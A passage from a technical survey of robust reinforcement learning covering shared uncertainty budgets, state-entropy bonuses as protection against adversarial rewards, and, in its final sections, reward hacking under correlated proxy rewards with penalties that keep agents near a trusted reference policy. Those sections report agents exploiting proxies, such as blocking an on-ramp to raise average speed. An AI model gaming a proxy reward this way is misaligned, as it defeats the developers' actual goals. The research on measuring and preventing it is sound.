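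The assumption rules out the method entirely when any transition has probability zero, as in every process with deterministic moves, because the largest allowed budget is then zero. Derman and colleagues' regularizer for dynamics had the same limitation. The rank-one form fails in these problems because the adversary cannot reduce a probability that is already zero. The version of the approximation that keeps impossible transitions at probability zero avoids this, but only for small budgets.

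### An earlier method for general sets

In an early version of their paper, first posted in May 2023, Li and colleagues already describe an algorithm that finds the worst kernel when a shared budget limits changes to the dynamics. The February 2025 paper's claim to be the first to evaluate policies under such a budget is therefore wrong. In the version presented at NeurIPS later in 2025, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge methods with "exponential iteration complexity or significant accuracy gaps" and claim only the first polynomial-time algorithm for $p=1$.

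Li and colleagues studied shared budgets because they arise when a planner estimates the kernel from data. With a large sample, the smallest region that contains the true kernel with a given probability is approximately an ellipsoid, which couples all the states. Their method accepts any convex uncertainty set. The adversary controls a list of parameters $\xi$ that determine the kernel, so the planner can exclude impossible transitions or let several transitions depend on one parameter.

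The adversary improves its attack by following a gradient:

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]\,\nabla_\xi P(s'|s,a).$$

This is the slope of the return, so the adversary moves in the opposite direction. After every step, it recalculates $d$ and $v$ for the current altered kernel. As with RARL's adversary, frequently visited pairs contribute most.

Following the gradient can lead to a kernel that is only locally worst. Li and colleagues' exact algorithm therefore adds random noise to each step, so that the search can escape local solutions, and then moves the parameters back to the nearest allowed values. With enough steps, the expected loss it finds is as close to the worst as the planner wants, but the number of steps required for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

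The faster algorithm is a version of Frank–Wolfe. It finds the kernel that would do the most harm if the return were linear in the kernel, moves part of the way toward it, and repeats. For costs between 0 and 1, it stops within $8\gamma^2/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5)$ rounds. With a norm budget, if the algorithm starts from the nominal kernel, the solution to its first linear problem is the small-budget approximation.

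The error in the resulting loss is at most

$$\delta_d\,(2\epsilon+\delta_{\mathcal P}).$$

The factor $\delta_d$ measures how much visits can differ between kernels, and $\delta_{\mathcal P}$ measures how much more harm the adversary could do, to first order, if each state had its own budget. With separate budgets, $\delta_{\mathcal P}$ is zero and the algorithm finds the true worst case. But the guarantee is weak for strongly coupled sets. Suppose the agent visits 100 states equally often and the budget uses the 2-norm. Separate budgets of the same radius would allow ten times the first-order loss of the shared budget, so the bound permits an error at least nine times the shared-budget loss.

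*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) predicts a similar penalty in continuous time. If states shared a budget, its regret analysis would need an extra term that grows with the distance between the shared-budget uncertainty set and the nearest set with separate budgets.

### From evaluation to a robust policy

After finding the worst kernel for a policy, a planner can improve the policy with the ordinary policy gradient under that kernel, then find the worst kernel again. Kumar and colleagues also write this gradient in terms of nominal quantities. Part of it steers the agent away from actions that lead to states where the adversary has used its budget, and this effect is stronger when state values differ more.

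Unlike in the reward case, the planner cannot simplify the search by choosing visits directly. The adversary can send the agent to any state, so the loss depends, through $v_b$, on how often the agent would visit each state from every possible starting point. Kumar and colleagues plotted these tables of visits for 10 million random policies in a three-state problem, and the set did not appear to be convex.

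They state that their policy-gradient method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ steps for an error of $\epsilon$. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 256, compared with 2 for Gadot and colleagues' reward budgets. The bound comes from on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ policy updates, each with a binary search for the worst loss. At update $n$, the search must be accurate to within about $\gamma^n$, which takes about $n$ steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, this tolerance falls below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic after about 350 updates.

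Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that so much accuracy is unnecessary. Their actor-critic algorithm also needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates, but its tolerance stays fixed. Combining it with binary search would bring the total to about $\epsilon^{-4}\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps. For general sets, the $\epsilon^{-4}$ count excludes the work of finding the worst kernel each time, which can take exponentially long.

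The $\epsilon^{-4}$ results are open to question. Kumar and colleagues take theirs from a 2023 proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik. Li and colleagues point out that this proof relies on an implicit assumption that each policy has only finitely many worst kernels. Their own proof relies on gradient dominance, the property that the worst-case return has a noticeable slope at every policy that is far from optimal. When the slope is small, they conclude that the return under some single worst kernel has a small slope too. This doesn't follow in general if several kernels are equally harmful, because their slopes can cancel out.

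In the two-route example with a reward budget and $p=1$, the slope jumps at the optimum. At that point, a mixture of the two worst reward tables is also a worst table, and its slope is zero. With uncertain dynamics, the return is not linear in the kernel, so a mixture of two worst kernels may not be a worst kernel. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives counterexamples to properties of this kind and conditions under which they hold.

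Kumar and colleagues report no experiments that train a deep network, and they leave policy improvement with deep networks to future work. Their evaluation method requires the full nominal kernel and a matrix calculation in which the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so it does not apply directly to a simulated robot.

### Average reward and agents that learn

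So far the agent has committed to a stationary policy, which gives the adversary a predictable pattern of visits to exploit. An agent with memory can instead learn which kernel it faces. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* studies such agents when the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward per step. The adversary still chooses one kernel and keeps it.

The main theorem concerns policies whose regret, compared with the best policy for the kernel in force, grows more slowly than time under every kernel in the uncertainty set. Any policy with this property is robustly optimal, whatever the form of the budget. Its worst-case average reward is

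$$\min_{P}\ \max_{\pi}\ (\text{average reward of } \pi \text{ under } P),$$

the same as if the agent knew the adversary's choice in advance. The proof is short: learning costs the agent some reward, but this cost becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

Such an agent can do much better than any stationary policy. In the earlier process where the adversary decides which action leads to the good state, the best stationary policy picks each action half the time and averages 0.25 per step, while an agent that remembers the result of its first trip averages 0.5. As with discounted rewards, this advantage disappears if the adversary can also mix the two kernels.

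Learning can also help without raising the guarantee. Suppose the agent in the two-route example makes repeated trips, and an adversary with the budget above uses all of it on A, leaving A worth 0.5 and B worth 0.9. A learning agent eventually earns 0.9 per trip, while the policy that takes A with probability $4/7$ earns 0.67. The adversary can still limit both agents to 0.6 by making the two routes equally good.

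The theorem does not apply if the agent cannot undo a wrong action. In the paper's three-state counterexample, one action leads permanently to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the adversary chooses which is which. Every policy loses at least half the achievable average reward under one of the two transition kernels. The paper therefore assumes weak communication, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states it eventually leaves for good under every stationary policy. Standard learning algorithms then provide a robustly optimal policy. With discounted rewards, early mistakes never become negligible, so learning has no such guarantee.

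An agent can start very poorly and still have a good long-run average, since even a million wasted steps do not affect that average. The paper therefore also measures transient value, the agent's long-run total reward minus what it would have collected by earning the robust average at every step. For ordinary learning algorithms, transient value can fall without limit because they never stop exploring.

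The paper's alternative policy works in stages of increasing length. In each stage, the agent follows the best policy for the worst kernel and runs a statistical test after every step of whether its observations fit that kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. False alarms become rarer with each stage. This policy is also robustly optimal, and its transient value never falls below a fixed limit, which depends on how much the values of different starting states can differ under the worst kernel. However, the agent must know the worst kernel to use this policy, and the paper gives no efficient way to find one.

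Other recent work on average reward focuses more on computation. Satheesh and coauthors obtained efficiency guarantees for shared budgets and general types of policy by converting the problem to a discounted one with an entropy bonus, according to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees for learning from limited data under weak communication, but only for separate budgets.

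## 2025: rewarding evenly spread visits

The penalties for shared reward and dynamics budgets are hard to use in large problems because they require knowing how often the agent visits each state. Exploration researchers had already faced this difficulty and have practical ways to estimate state entropy, which is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. Many of them train agents with a bonus for it. In June 2025, Ashlag and colleagues showed that this bonus also protects against an adversary that knows how often the agent visits each state.

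### The adversary behind the bonus

Let $d(s)$ be the agent's visits to state $s$, scaled to sum to 1 so that returns are per step, and let $S$ be the number of states. State entropy is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log d(s).$$

The entropy $H(d)$ is zero for an agent that stays in one state and $\log S$ for one that visits all $S$ states equally often. The agent maximizes its return plus $\alpha H(d)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus.

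Now let $\delta(s)$ be the adversary's cut to the average reward the agent collects in state $s$. The adversary may choose any cuts that satisfy

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s e^{\delta(s)/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon.$$

This single limit covers all states. Cuts can be negative, so the adversary can cut the reward more in one state by raising it in others.

Ashlag and colleagues find the worst cuts with the convex conjugate, as in the work of 2021 and 2022. Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, gives a shorter proof:

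1. The cuts lower the return by $\sum_s d(s)\,\delta(s)$. Since $\delta(s)=\alpha\log e^{\delta(s)/\alpha}$, this equals
$$\alpha\sum_s d(s)\log\frac{e^{\delta(s)/\alpha}}{S\,d(s)}+\alpha\sum_s d(s)\log\big(S\,d(s)\big).$$
2. By Jensen's inequality, the first term is at most $\alpha\log\big(\frac1S\sum_s e^{\delta(s)/\alpha}\big)$, which the budget limits to $\epsilon$.
3. The second term is $\alpha(\log S-H(d))$, which the adversary cannot change.
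4. The loss reaches this maximum if the fraction in step 1 is the same in every state and the adversary uses its whole budget. Both hold when $\delta(s)=\alpha\log(S\,d(s))+\epsilon$.

The worst-case return is therefore

$$\langle d,r\rangle+\alpha H(d)-\alpha\log S-\epsilon.$$

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so an agent that maximizes its return plus the entropy bonus also maximizes its worst-case return, for any $\epsilon$.

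In state $s$, the worst cuts leave an average reward of $r(s)-\alpha\log(S\,d(s))-\epsilon$. The paper's formula omits the factor $S$, so its adversary leaves part of the budget unused and the resulting return is too high by $\alpha\log S$. The paper also divides each action's cut by that action's probability, which gives the right average but is undefined for an action the agent never takes. Cutting the reward of every action in a state equally avoids this problem. It also makes the uncertainty set the same for every policy, as in the standard robust problem, whereas the paper's set depends on the policy.

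Suppose each route in the two-route example is a state and $\alpha=0.1$. With only a single fork, the agent visits each route with the probability of choosing it, so the result is the same as for policy entropy, except that the adversary subtracts a further $\epsilon$ from both rewards. The agent does best by taking A with probability 0.73, and both routes are then worth $0.962-\epsilon$. With the paper's formula, they would be worth $1.031-\epsilon$.

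This adversary reacts less strongly to visits than one with a shared 2-norm budget. Doubling the visits to a state doubles the 2-norm cut, other things being equal, but adds only $\alpha\log 2$ to the cut here, or 0.07 in the example.

The budget also limits the average over states rather than the total. In the earlier example with 100 forks, the agent should always take A if the adversary has a total 2-norm budget of 0.5. With the state-entropy bonus, the agent should still take A 73% of the time at every fork, because an adversary with an average budget can make the same cuts at all 100 forks that it could make at one.

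### Policy, state and state-action entropy

Ashlag and colleagues compare this adversary with the adversaries that correspond to policy entropy and state-action entropy. State-action entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over state-action pairs. The table adds the constants missing from the paper's formulas and assumes $m$ actions in every state.

| Bonus | The adversary's limit | Worst cut |
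|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | $\alpha\log\frac1m\sum_a e^{\delta(s,a)/\alpha}$, averaged over the agent's visits, is at most $\epsilon$ | $\alpha\log\big(m\,\pi(a\mid s)\big)+\epsilon$ |
| State entropy | $\alpha\log\frac1S\sum_s e^{\delta(s)/\alpha}\le\epsilon$ | $\alpha\log\big(S\,d(s)\big)+\epsilon$ |
| State-action entropy | $\alpha\log\frac1{Sm}\sum_{s,a}e^{\delta(s,a)/\alpha}\le\epsilon$ | $\alpha\log\big(Sm\,d(s,a)\big)+\epsilon$ |

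Suppose the agent meets one fork on nine trips out of ten and another on the tenth, and takes A with probability 0.73 at both. Let the forks be the states and the routes the actions. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0$, the three adversaries make these cuts, where a negative number is an increase in reward:

| | Policy entropy | State entropy | State-action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy fork, route A | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.097 |
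| Busy fork, route B | −0.062 | 0.059 | −0.003 |
| Quiet fork, route A | 0.038 | −0.161 | −0.123 |
| Quiet fork, route B | −0.062 | −0.161 | −0.223 |

The policy-entropy adversary changes rewards in the same way at both forks. The state-entropy adversary changes rewards equally for both routes at a given fork, but it lowers them at the busy fork and raises them at the quiet one. State-action entropy is the sum of state entropy and average policy entropy, so its adversary changes each reward by the sum of the other two adversaries' changes.

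Here chance decides which fork the agent meets, so a state bonus that counts only visits to forks has no effect on the agent's choices. The bonus matters when the agent's choices affect which states it visits. Suppose there is a single fork and each route is a corridor of ten cells, with a reward of 1.0 at the end of A and 0.9 at the end of B. With $\alpha=0.1$, an agent with the policy-entropy bonus still takes A 73% of the time. An agent with the state-entropy bonus takes A only 52.5% of the time, because its choice at the fork determines its next ten visits and so counts ten times as much toward the bonus. If something blocks corridor A, the first agent reaches a reward on 27% of its trips and the second on 47.5%.

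Ashlag and colleagues describe the same difference more generally. Policy entropy tends to add randomness around one dominant path, while state entropy encourages the agent to use several good paths.

### How the strength of the bonus changes the budget

The parameter $\epsilon$ determines how much harm the adversary can do to an agent that visits all states equally. The strength $\alpha$ determines how far the adversary can concentrate its cuts. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the uncertainty set grows with $\alpha$ and derive the set's limits.

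As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the set shrinks to the cuts with $\delta(s)\le\epsilon$ in every state. Each state then has its own budget of $\epsilon$, and these equal budgets do not change which policy is best.

As $\alpha$ grows, the limit approaches a cap on the average cut,

$$\frac1S\sum_s\delta(s)\le\epsilon,$$

and the adversary can put the whole cut on one state. Suppose there are 100 states, $\epsilon=0.1$, and the adversary changes the reward in only one of them. It can cut that reward by 0.15 if $\alpha=0.01$, by 0.52 if $\alpha=0.1$ and by 2.4 if $\alpha=1$. In the limit it can cut it by 10.

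The researchers compare this limit to a 1-norm budget, under which the adversary can also put everything on the most visited state. But every change counts towards a 1-norm budget, while in this limit the adversary can offset cuts with increases. For example, it can cut A by a million and raise B by a million without using any of its budget. An agent can therefore lose an unlimited amount unless it visits all states equally often. As $\alpha$ grows, the agent in the two-route example moves towards taking each route half the time, and its guarantee approaches $0.95-\epsilon$.

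It is therefore hard to choose $\alpha$ from a known budget. An engineer who expects a total reward change of at most 0.5 can use that number directly in the $p$-norm penalty, but no value of $\alpha$ corresponds to it.

### A lower bound for changes to the dynamics

Ashlag and colleagues also derive a guarantee against an adversary that changes the transition kernel from $P$ to $\tilde P$. Let $\tilde d$ be the agent's visits under the altered kernel, and assume all rewards are positive. The proof follows the same steps as Eysenbach and Levine's proof for policy entropy, but it compares visits instead of transition probabilities, so $\log(d(s)/\tilde d(s))$ replaces the reward cut.

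The bound is

$$\text{worst-case return}\ \ge\ \exp\Big(\mathbb E_d[\log r]+\alpha\big(H(d)-\log S\big)-\epsilon\Big),$$

and it holds for every kernel with

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon.$$

For example, suppose the agent divides its time equally between two states with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, so its nominal return is 0.95. With $\alpha=1$ and $\epsilon=0.041$, the adversary can move a tenth of all visits from the better state to the worse one, which lowers the return to 0.94. The bound guarantees only 0.911, which adds little information because the return cannot fall below 0.9 under any kernel.

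The set describes how the altered dynamics affect the agent's visits, which Ashlag and colleagues consider an advantage over limits on abstract changes to a kernel. But the set depends on the policy, so two policies can have guarantees against different kernels. It also excludes any change, such as a new wall, that keeps the agent out of a state it used to visit, because $\tilde d(s)$ is then zero and the ratio infinite. If the agent visits any state with zero reward, the average of $\log r$ is minus infinity and the bound is zero, so the guarantee is uninformative for tasks that give a reward only at the goal.

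Adding a policy-entropy bonus of the same strength weakens the bound. The two bonuses sum to state-action entropy, so the term $\alpha(H(d)-\log S)$ gains a second part, $\alpha$ times the difference between average policy entropy and its maximum, $\log m$. This part is never positive. The set of kernels stays the same, because changing the dynamics alters how often the agent visits a state but not which actions it takes there. The added bonus therefore protects against action-specific cuts that this adversary cannot make. A weaker bound does not necessarily mean a weaker policy, and the researchers acknowledge that policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

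### Why no entropy bonus matches the worst case for dynamics

A bound is the most that entropy can provide here. Suppose some regularizer $\Omega$ depended only on the policy and the nominal kernel, and adding it to the return gave the exact worst-case return for every reward function. Ashlag and colleagues rule this out by considering a reward of $c$ in every state:

1. The agent earns $c$ per step under every kernel, so its nominal and worst-case returns are both $c$.
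2. The regularizer must therefore be zero for this policy and kernel.
3. The argument works for every policy and kernel, so the regularizer is always zero.

A regularizer that matches the worst case for dynamics must therefore depend on the reward, as the small-budget approximation for a shared dynamics budget does.

The researchers conclude that entropy bonuses cannot solve any robust problem with uncertain dynamics. The proof alone doesn't show this, because a regularizer could give the wrong return and still lead to the right policy, and every policy is optimal when the reward is constant.

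Dividing all rewards by 100 also divides every worst-case return by 100, so the most robust policy stays the same. But the entropy bonus does not shrink with the rewards, so in the two-route example with $\alpha=0.1$, the agent's probability of taking A falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Except in special cases, an entropy bonus of fixed strength therefore cannot produce the most robust policy at every reward scale, though a well-chosen strength may still work for a particular task.

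### Harm to the worst outcomes

An agent can have bad luck even when its model is correct. A common measure of this risk is the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of all outcomes. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for an entropy bonus of any strength, any chosen fraction and any amount of harm, there is a decision process in which the bonus lowers this average by that amount.

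Their construction offers the agent a safe action and a gamble with almost the same average return. To do the same in the two-route example, suppose A always pays 1.0, while B pays 11 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. Without a bonus, the agent always takes A and earns 1.0. With a policy-entropy bonus and $\alpha=0.1$, it takes B on 27% of trips, and its average over the worst 5% of trips is about −48. If B instead pays 101 or −900 with the same probabilities, its average is still 0.9 and the agent still takes it on 27% of trips, but the worst 5% average about −484.

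A state-entropy bonus can make the gamble, B, more attractive. If B's good and bad outcomes lead to different states, taking B spreads the agent's visits, and the bonus rewards that spread as if the agent had chosen to vary its behaviour. The agent then takes B on 34% of trips.

### Estimating entropy from nearby visits

In a continuous environment, an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits does not work. The usual alternative measures the distance from each recorded state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the others. In parts of the environment the agent visits often, the neighbours are close. For $N$ recorded states in $D$ dimensions, the entropy estimate is

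$$\hat H=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{N\,V_D\,R_i^D}{k}+C_k,$$

where $R_i$ is the distance for state $i$, $V_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and $C_k$ is a known correction.

In practice, Ashlag and colleagues add a multiple of $\log(1+R_i)$ to the agent's reward in each recorded state. This bonus is larger in states the agent rarely visits, so it substitutes for the adversary's $-\alpha\log d(s)$. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train on the new reward. They start with a strong bonus and gradually reduce it, as is common with this method.

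Estimating the state entropy can take a lot of data. With $n$ independent runs, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is the number of state dimensions, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the return or the policy entropy. Halving the error takes four times as many runs for the return, but 1,024 times as many for the entropy of a ten-dimensional state. A common remedy is to measure entropy over only a few features of the state, since with two features the error shrinks at the same $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

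Too few runs can also teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, distinguish between the entropy of an agent's average visits and the average entropy of its individual runs, which is never larger. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. A policy without memory chooses a room at random, returns to the middle and chooses again, so half its runs cover the same room twice even though its visits are even on average. An agent that remembers where it has been can explore both rooms every time without randomizing. Mutti and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy with memory is always enough to maximize the entropy of single runs, although finding the best one is NP-hard.

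Maximizing the entropy of state visits within single runs is the wrong target for robustness, because the agent can then behave the same way on every run, which makes it easy to predict. Ashlag and colleagues give the example of a grid with two rows and six columns. An agent that maximizes single-run entropy always takes the longest route to the goal, because that route passes through the most cells. The detour earns less reward, and a single obstacle can block it.

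The two-route example shows how many runs it takes to correct this. Suppose the agent calculates entropy from the routes it took on a batch of trips, with $\alpha=0.1$. If the batch is a single trip, it contains only one route, so the entropy is zero whatever the agent's policy, and the agent does best by always taking A. With two trips per batch, its best probability of taking A is 0.86. With four, it is 0.74, close to the 0.73 that is best with unlimited data.

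### Walls, moved goals and a blocked path

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents with no bonus, with a policy-entropy bonus and with a state-entropy bonus, then changed the environment without retraining them. The state-entropy agents also received some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. For each method, the researchers chose the strongest bonus that reduced the nominal return by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents per method from different random seeds and tested each for 200 episodes.

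The first set of tests used MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent learned to cross an empty eight-by-eight grid, with a reward only for reaching the opposite corner. The second set used Pusher, in which a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. An episode counted as a success if the puck finished within 0.1 units of the goal. The researchers plotted success rates as curves, and for MiniGrid they plotted them for every time limit because the ranking at a single limit can be misleading.

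| Change after training | How the researchers made it | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Large wall in MiniGrid | A wall six cells long in a random column | State entropy well ahead of both other methods |
| Scattered obstacles in MiniGrid | Seven random cells blocked | Policy entropy slightly ahead of state entropy, no bonus far behind |
| Moved goal in MiniGrid | A random cell other than the start | State entropy first, then policy entropy, then no bonus |
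| Blocked path in Pusher | Three blocks, each 3 cm wide, between the puck and the goal | State entropy well ahead of both other methods |

These results fit the corridor example. A large obstacle can close one path, so it helps to have others, whereas small scattered obstacles call for small deviations, which policy entropy also encourages. In the moved-goal test, state entropy had the largest advantage when the new goal was far from the old one. An agent that covers more of the grid is more likely to come across a goal in a random place, so this test partly measures the coverage that the bonus rewards.

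No adversary optimized any of these changes. The MiniGrid changes were random, and the researchers placed the Pusher blocks by hand across the direct line from the puck to the goal. Every method faced the same blocks, even if its agent usually pushed the puck along another path. The blocks therefore test how well agents cope when the obvious path closes, but an adversary that knew each agent's visits would put them where that agent's puck went most often. The state-entropy agents would probably lose some of their advantage against such an adversary, though the theory for reward changes suggests they would keep part of it. The lower bound for dynamics does not apply to the walls or blocks, because they close off places the agents used to visit.

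To separate the effects of the two bonuses in Pusher, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both and trained it for another two million steps with only the state entropy bonus. Its policy entropy dropped sharply, but its return, state entropy and success with the blocks in place stayed about the same. Policy entropy therefore seems to have mattered mainly for stable training.

A stronger state-entropy bonus improved success against the blocks up to a point, but further increases made little difference. The researchers relate this to their theorem on the limits of the uncertainty set, but that theorem is about changes to the reward, and the blocks change the dynamics.

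The number of runs behind each entropy estimate mattered more. Every version used 32 runs per update but divided them into groups of different sizes and estimated entropy separately in each group. With small groups, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy against the blocks, though with groups of four the two were too close to separate with confidence. Performance without the blocks hardly changed, so testing only the nominal task would not reveal the problem. Entropy in this task covered only the puck's two coordinates, and in two dimensions the error in the entropy estimate shrinks as fast as the error in the return estimate. Slow convergence in high dimensions therefore cannot explain the result, and the tendency towards predictable behaviour is a more likely cause. The agents also had a recurrent network, which gave them the memory needed to spread their visits within a single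 run.

### Follow-up work in 2026

One way to avoid the problem with small groups is to calculate visits without running the agent. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, do this for agents that maximize state-action entropy and have no other reward. In a related problem that also penalizes departures from a reference policy, the optimal policy's visits are the product of two tables,

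$$d(s,a)=u(s,a)\,v(s,a).$$

The tables are eigenvectors of a matrix that combines the dynamics, the reference policy and the reward. The first table depends on where the agent can go next, and the second on how it could have arrived. The reward here is $-\log d(s,a)$, which depends on the tables, so the matrix depends on its own eigenvectors. The method solves for both tables by repeating a single update, which provably converges. It then uses the resulting policy as the new reference and repeats the process until the penalty for departing from the reference disappears.

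This method could provide exact visits for a state-entropy adversary, but it has only been worked out for deterministic dynamics and tested in small grid worlds with a known transition table. An agent rewarded only for spreading its visits evenly corresponds to an unlimited $\alpha$, so Adamczyk and colleagues would have to add a task's own reward to train a robust agent for that task.

Other researchers try to make the state entropy objective itself robust. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Utility*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) train agents for objectives such as pure exploration when the environment may change. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an adversary change the objective. For example, an agent may learn to explore evenly according to certain features of each state, and those features may differ when the agent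 is in use. A shared reward budget is the special case in which the objective is linear in the visits. If the adversary's problem is strongly concave, their method approaches a point where small policy changes no longer help, at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds. A second method covers problems that are not strongly concave, where ordinary alternating updates can cycle.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build on Ashlag and colleagues' equality between entropy bonuses and worst-case rewards. They point out that many reward changes in an uncertainty set do not affect which policy is best. Husain and colleagues' analysis included changes of this kind. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, changes every policy's return by the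 same amount. An adversary that searches for harmful rewards by trial and error can waste trials on such changes.

Their method learns a suitable $\Phi$ with a neural network, subtracts the corresponding terms from the reward, and then trains as usual. In theory this leaves each policy's worst-case return unchanged, so any benefit must come from easier training. On eight tasks with unaltered rewards, the method raised returns by 9% to 38% for agents with a policy-entropy bonus and by 12% to 108% for agents with a KL penalty. When the researchers altered Walker2d's rewards during training, the return under the true reward was −188 with the method and −260 with policy entropy alone. Returns fell steadily as the researchers added the subtracted terms back.

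They also trained agents in a small grid world against an adversary with a shared 2-norm budget for reward changes. Removing the redundant changes raised the worst-case return, because the adversary no longer wasted its updates. However, Gadot and colleagues' formula gives this adversary's best reward changes directly from the agent's visits, so in a grid this small the adversary would not have needed to search for them.

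## 2025 and 2026: adversaries that compare visits with a trusted policy

Designers rarely write down the reward they want. They train on a proxy, such as user ratings in place of helpful conversation, and the agent may find a strategy that scores well without doing what they intended. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls this reward hacking and surveys how it arises in current systems. The budgets in the previous sections limit the size of the difference between the true reward and the proxy, but a hacked proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations its designers didn't consider.

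In *Correlated Proxies*, presented at ICLR in 2025, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measure the quality of a proxy reward over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. This policy might be a model of human drivers or a standard medical controller. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward over those states and actions is $r>0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

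In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But an agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramp with its autonomous cars, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never cause this situation.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

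Let $\mu$ be the reference policy's table of visits and $d$ the agent's, both scaled to sum to 1. Standardize the two rewards by subtracting the reference policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation over its visits. Call the standardized proxy $\tilde z$ and the standardized true reward $z$. The agent's averages of these, $m$ for the proxy and $g$ for the true reward, are its gains over the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the agent's visits depart from the reference:

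$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{\mu(s,a)} - 1.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues bound the true gain in three steps:

1. Over the reference policy's visits, the difference $\tilde z - r z$ has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$.
2. Its average over the agent's visits is $m - rg$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.
3. Rearranging gives

$$g \ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(m - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

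The agent should therefore maximize the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

Chatbot developers already use a penalty of this kind, but it is usually the KL divergence between action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the chi-squared divergence between visit frequencies, which increases more sharply when the agent visits states that the reference policy rarely visits. If an agent spends 1% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 0.01%, this adds about 1 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 0.05 to the KL divergence.

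Measuring visits matters because small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a true gain. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, penalties on visits and on action probabilities are the same.

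Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains on the proxy reward minus $\lambda\,(d/\mu)/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The subtracted term is the gradient of the penalty, as in the reward-adversary methods of earlier sections, so the agent loses the most reward in states it visits much more often than the reference policy does. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty set to its best strength. Higher is better.

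| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
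| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political consequences. The glucose proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. In the tomato grid, the proxy gives a robot a large bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered. The chatbot's proxy is a small reward model used in place of a larger one.

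Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference policy. The visitation penalty beat the action penalty in all four tasks where the two penalties differ. It closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The results would probably be worse in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength.

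### The worst reward with the same correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the assumption about correlation into an uncertainty set. Their adversary sees the agent's visits and picks the most harmful reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. The correlation constrains the whole reward table, so how much the adversary can change the reward in one state depends on its changes in the others.

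The worst reward has a geometric derivation. Over the reference policy's visits, one can treat standardized reward tables as arrows of length 1, and the correlation of two tables is the cosine of the angle between them. Any allowed true reward then splits into a part along the proxy and a part at right angles to it:

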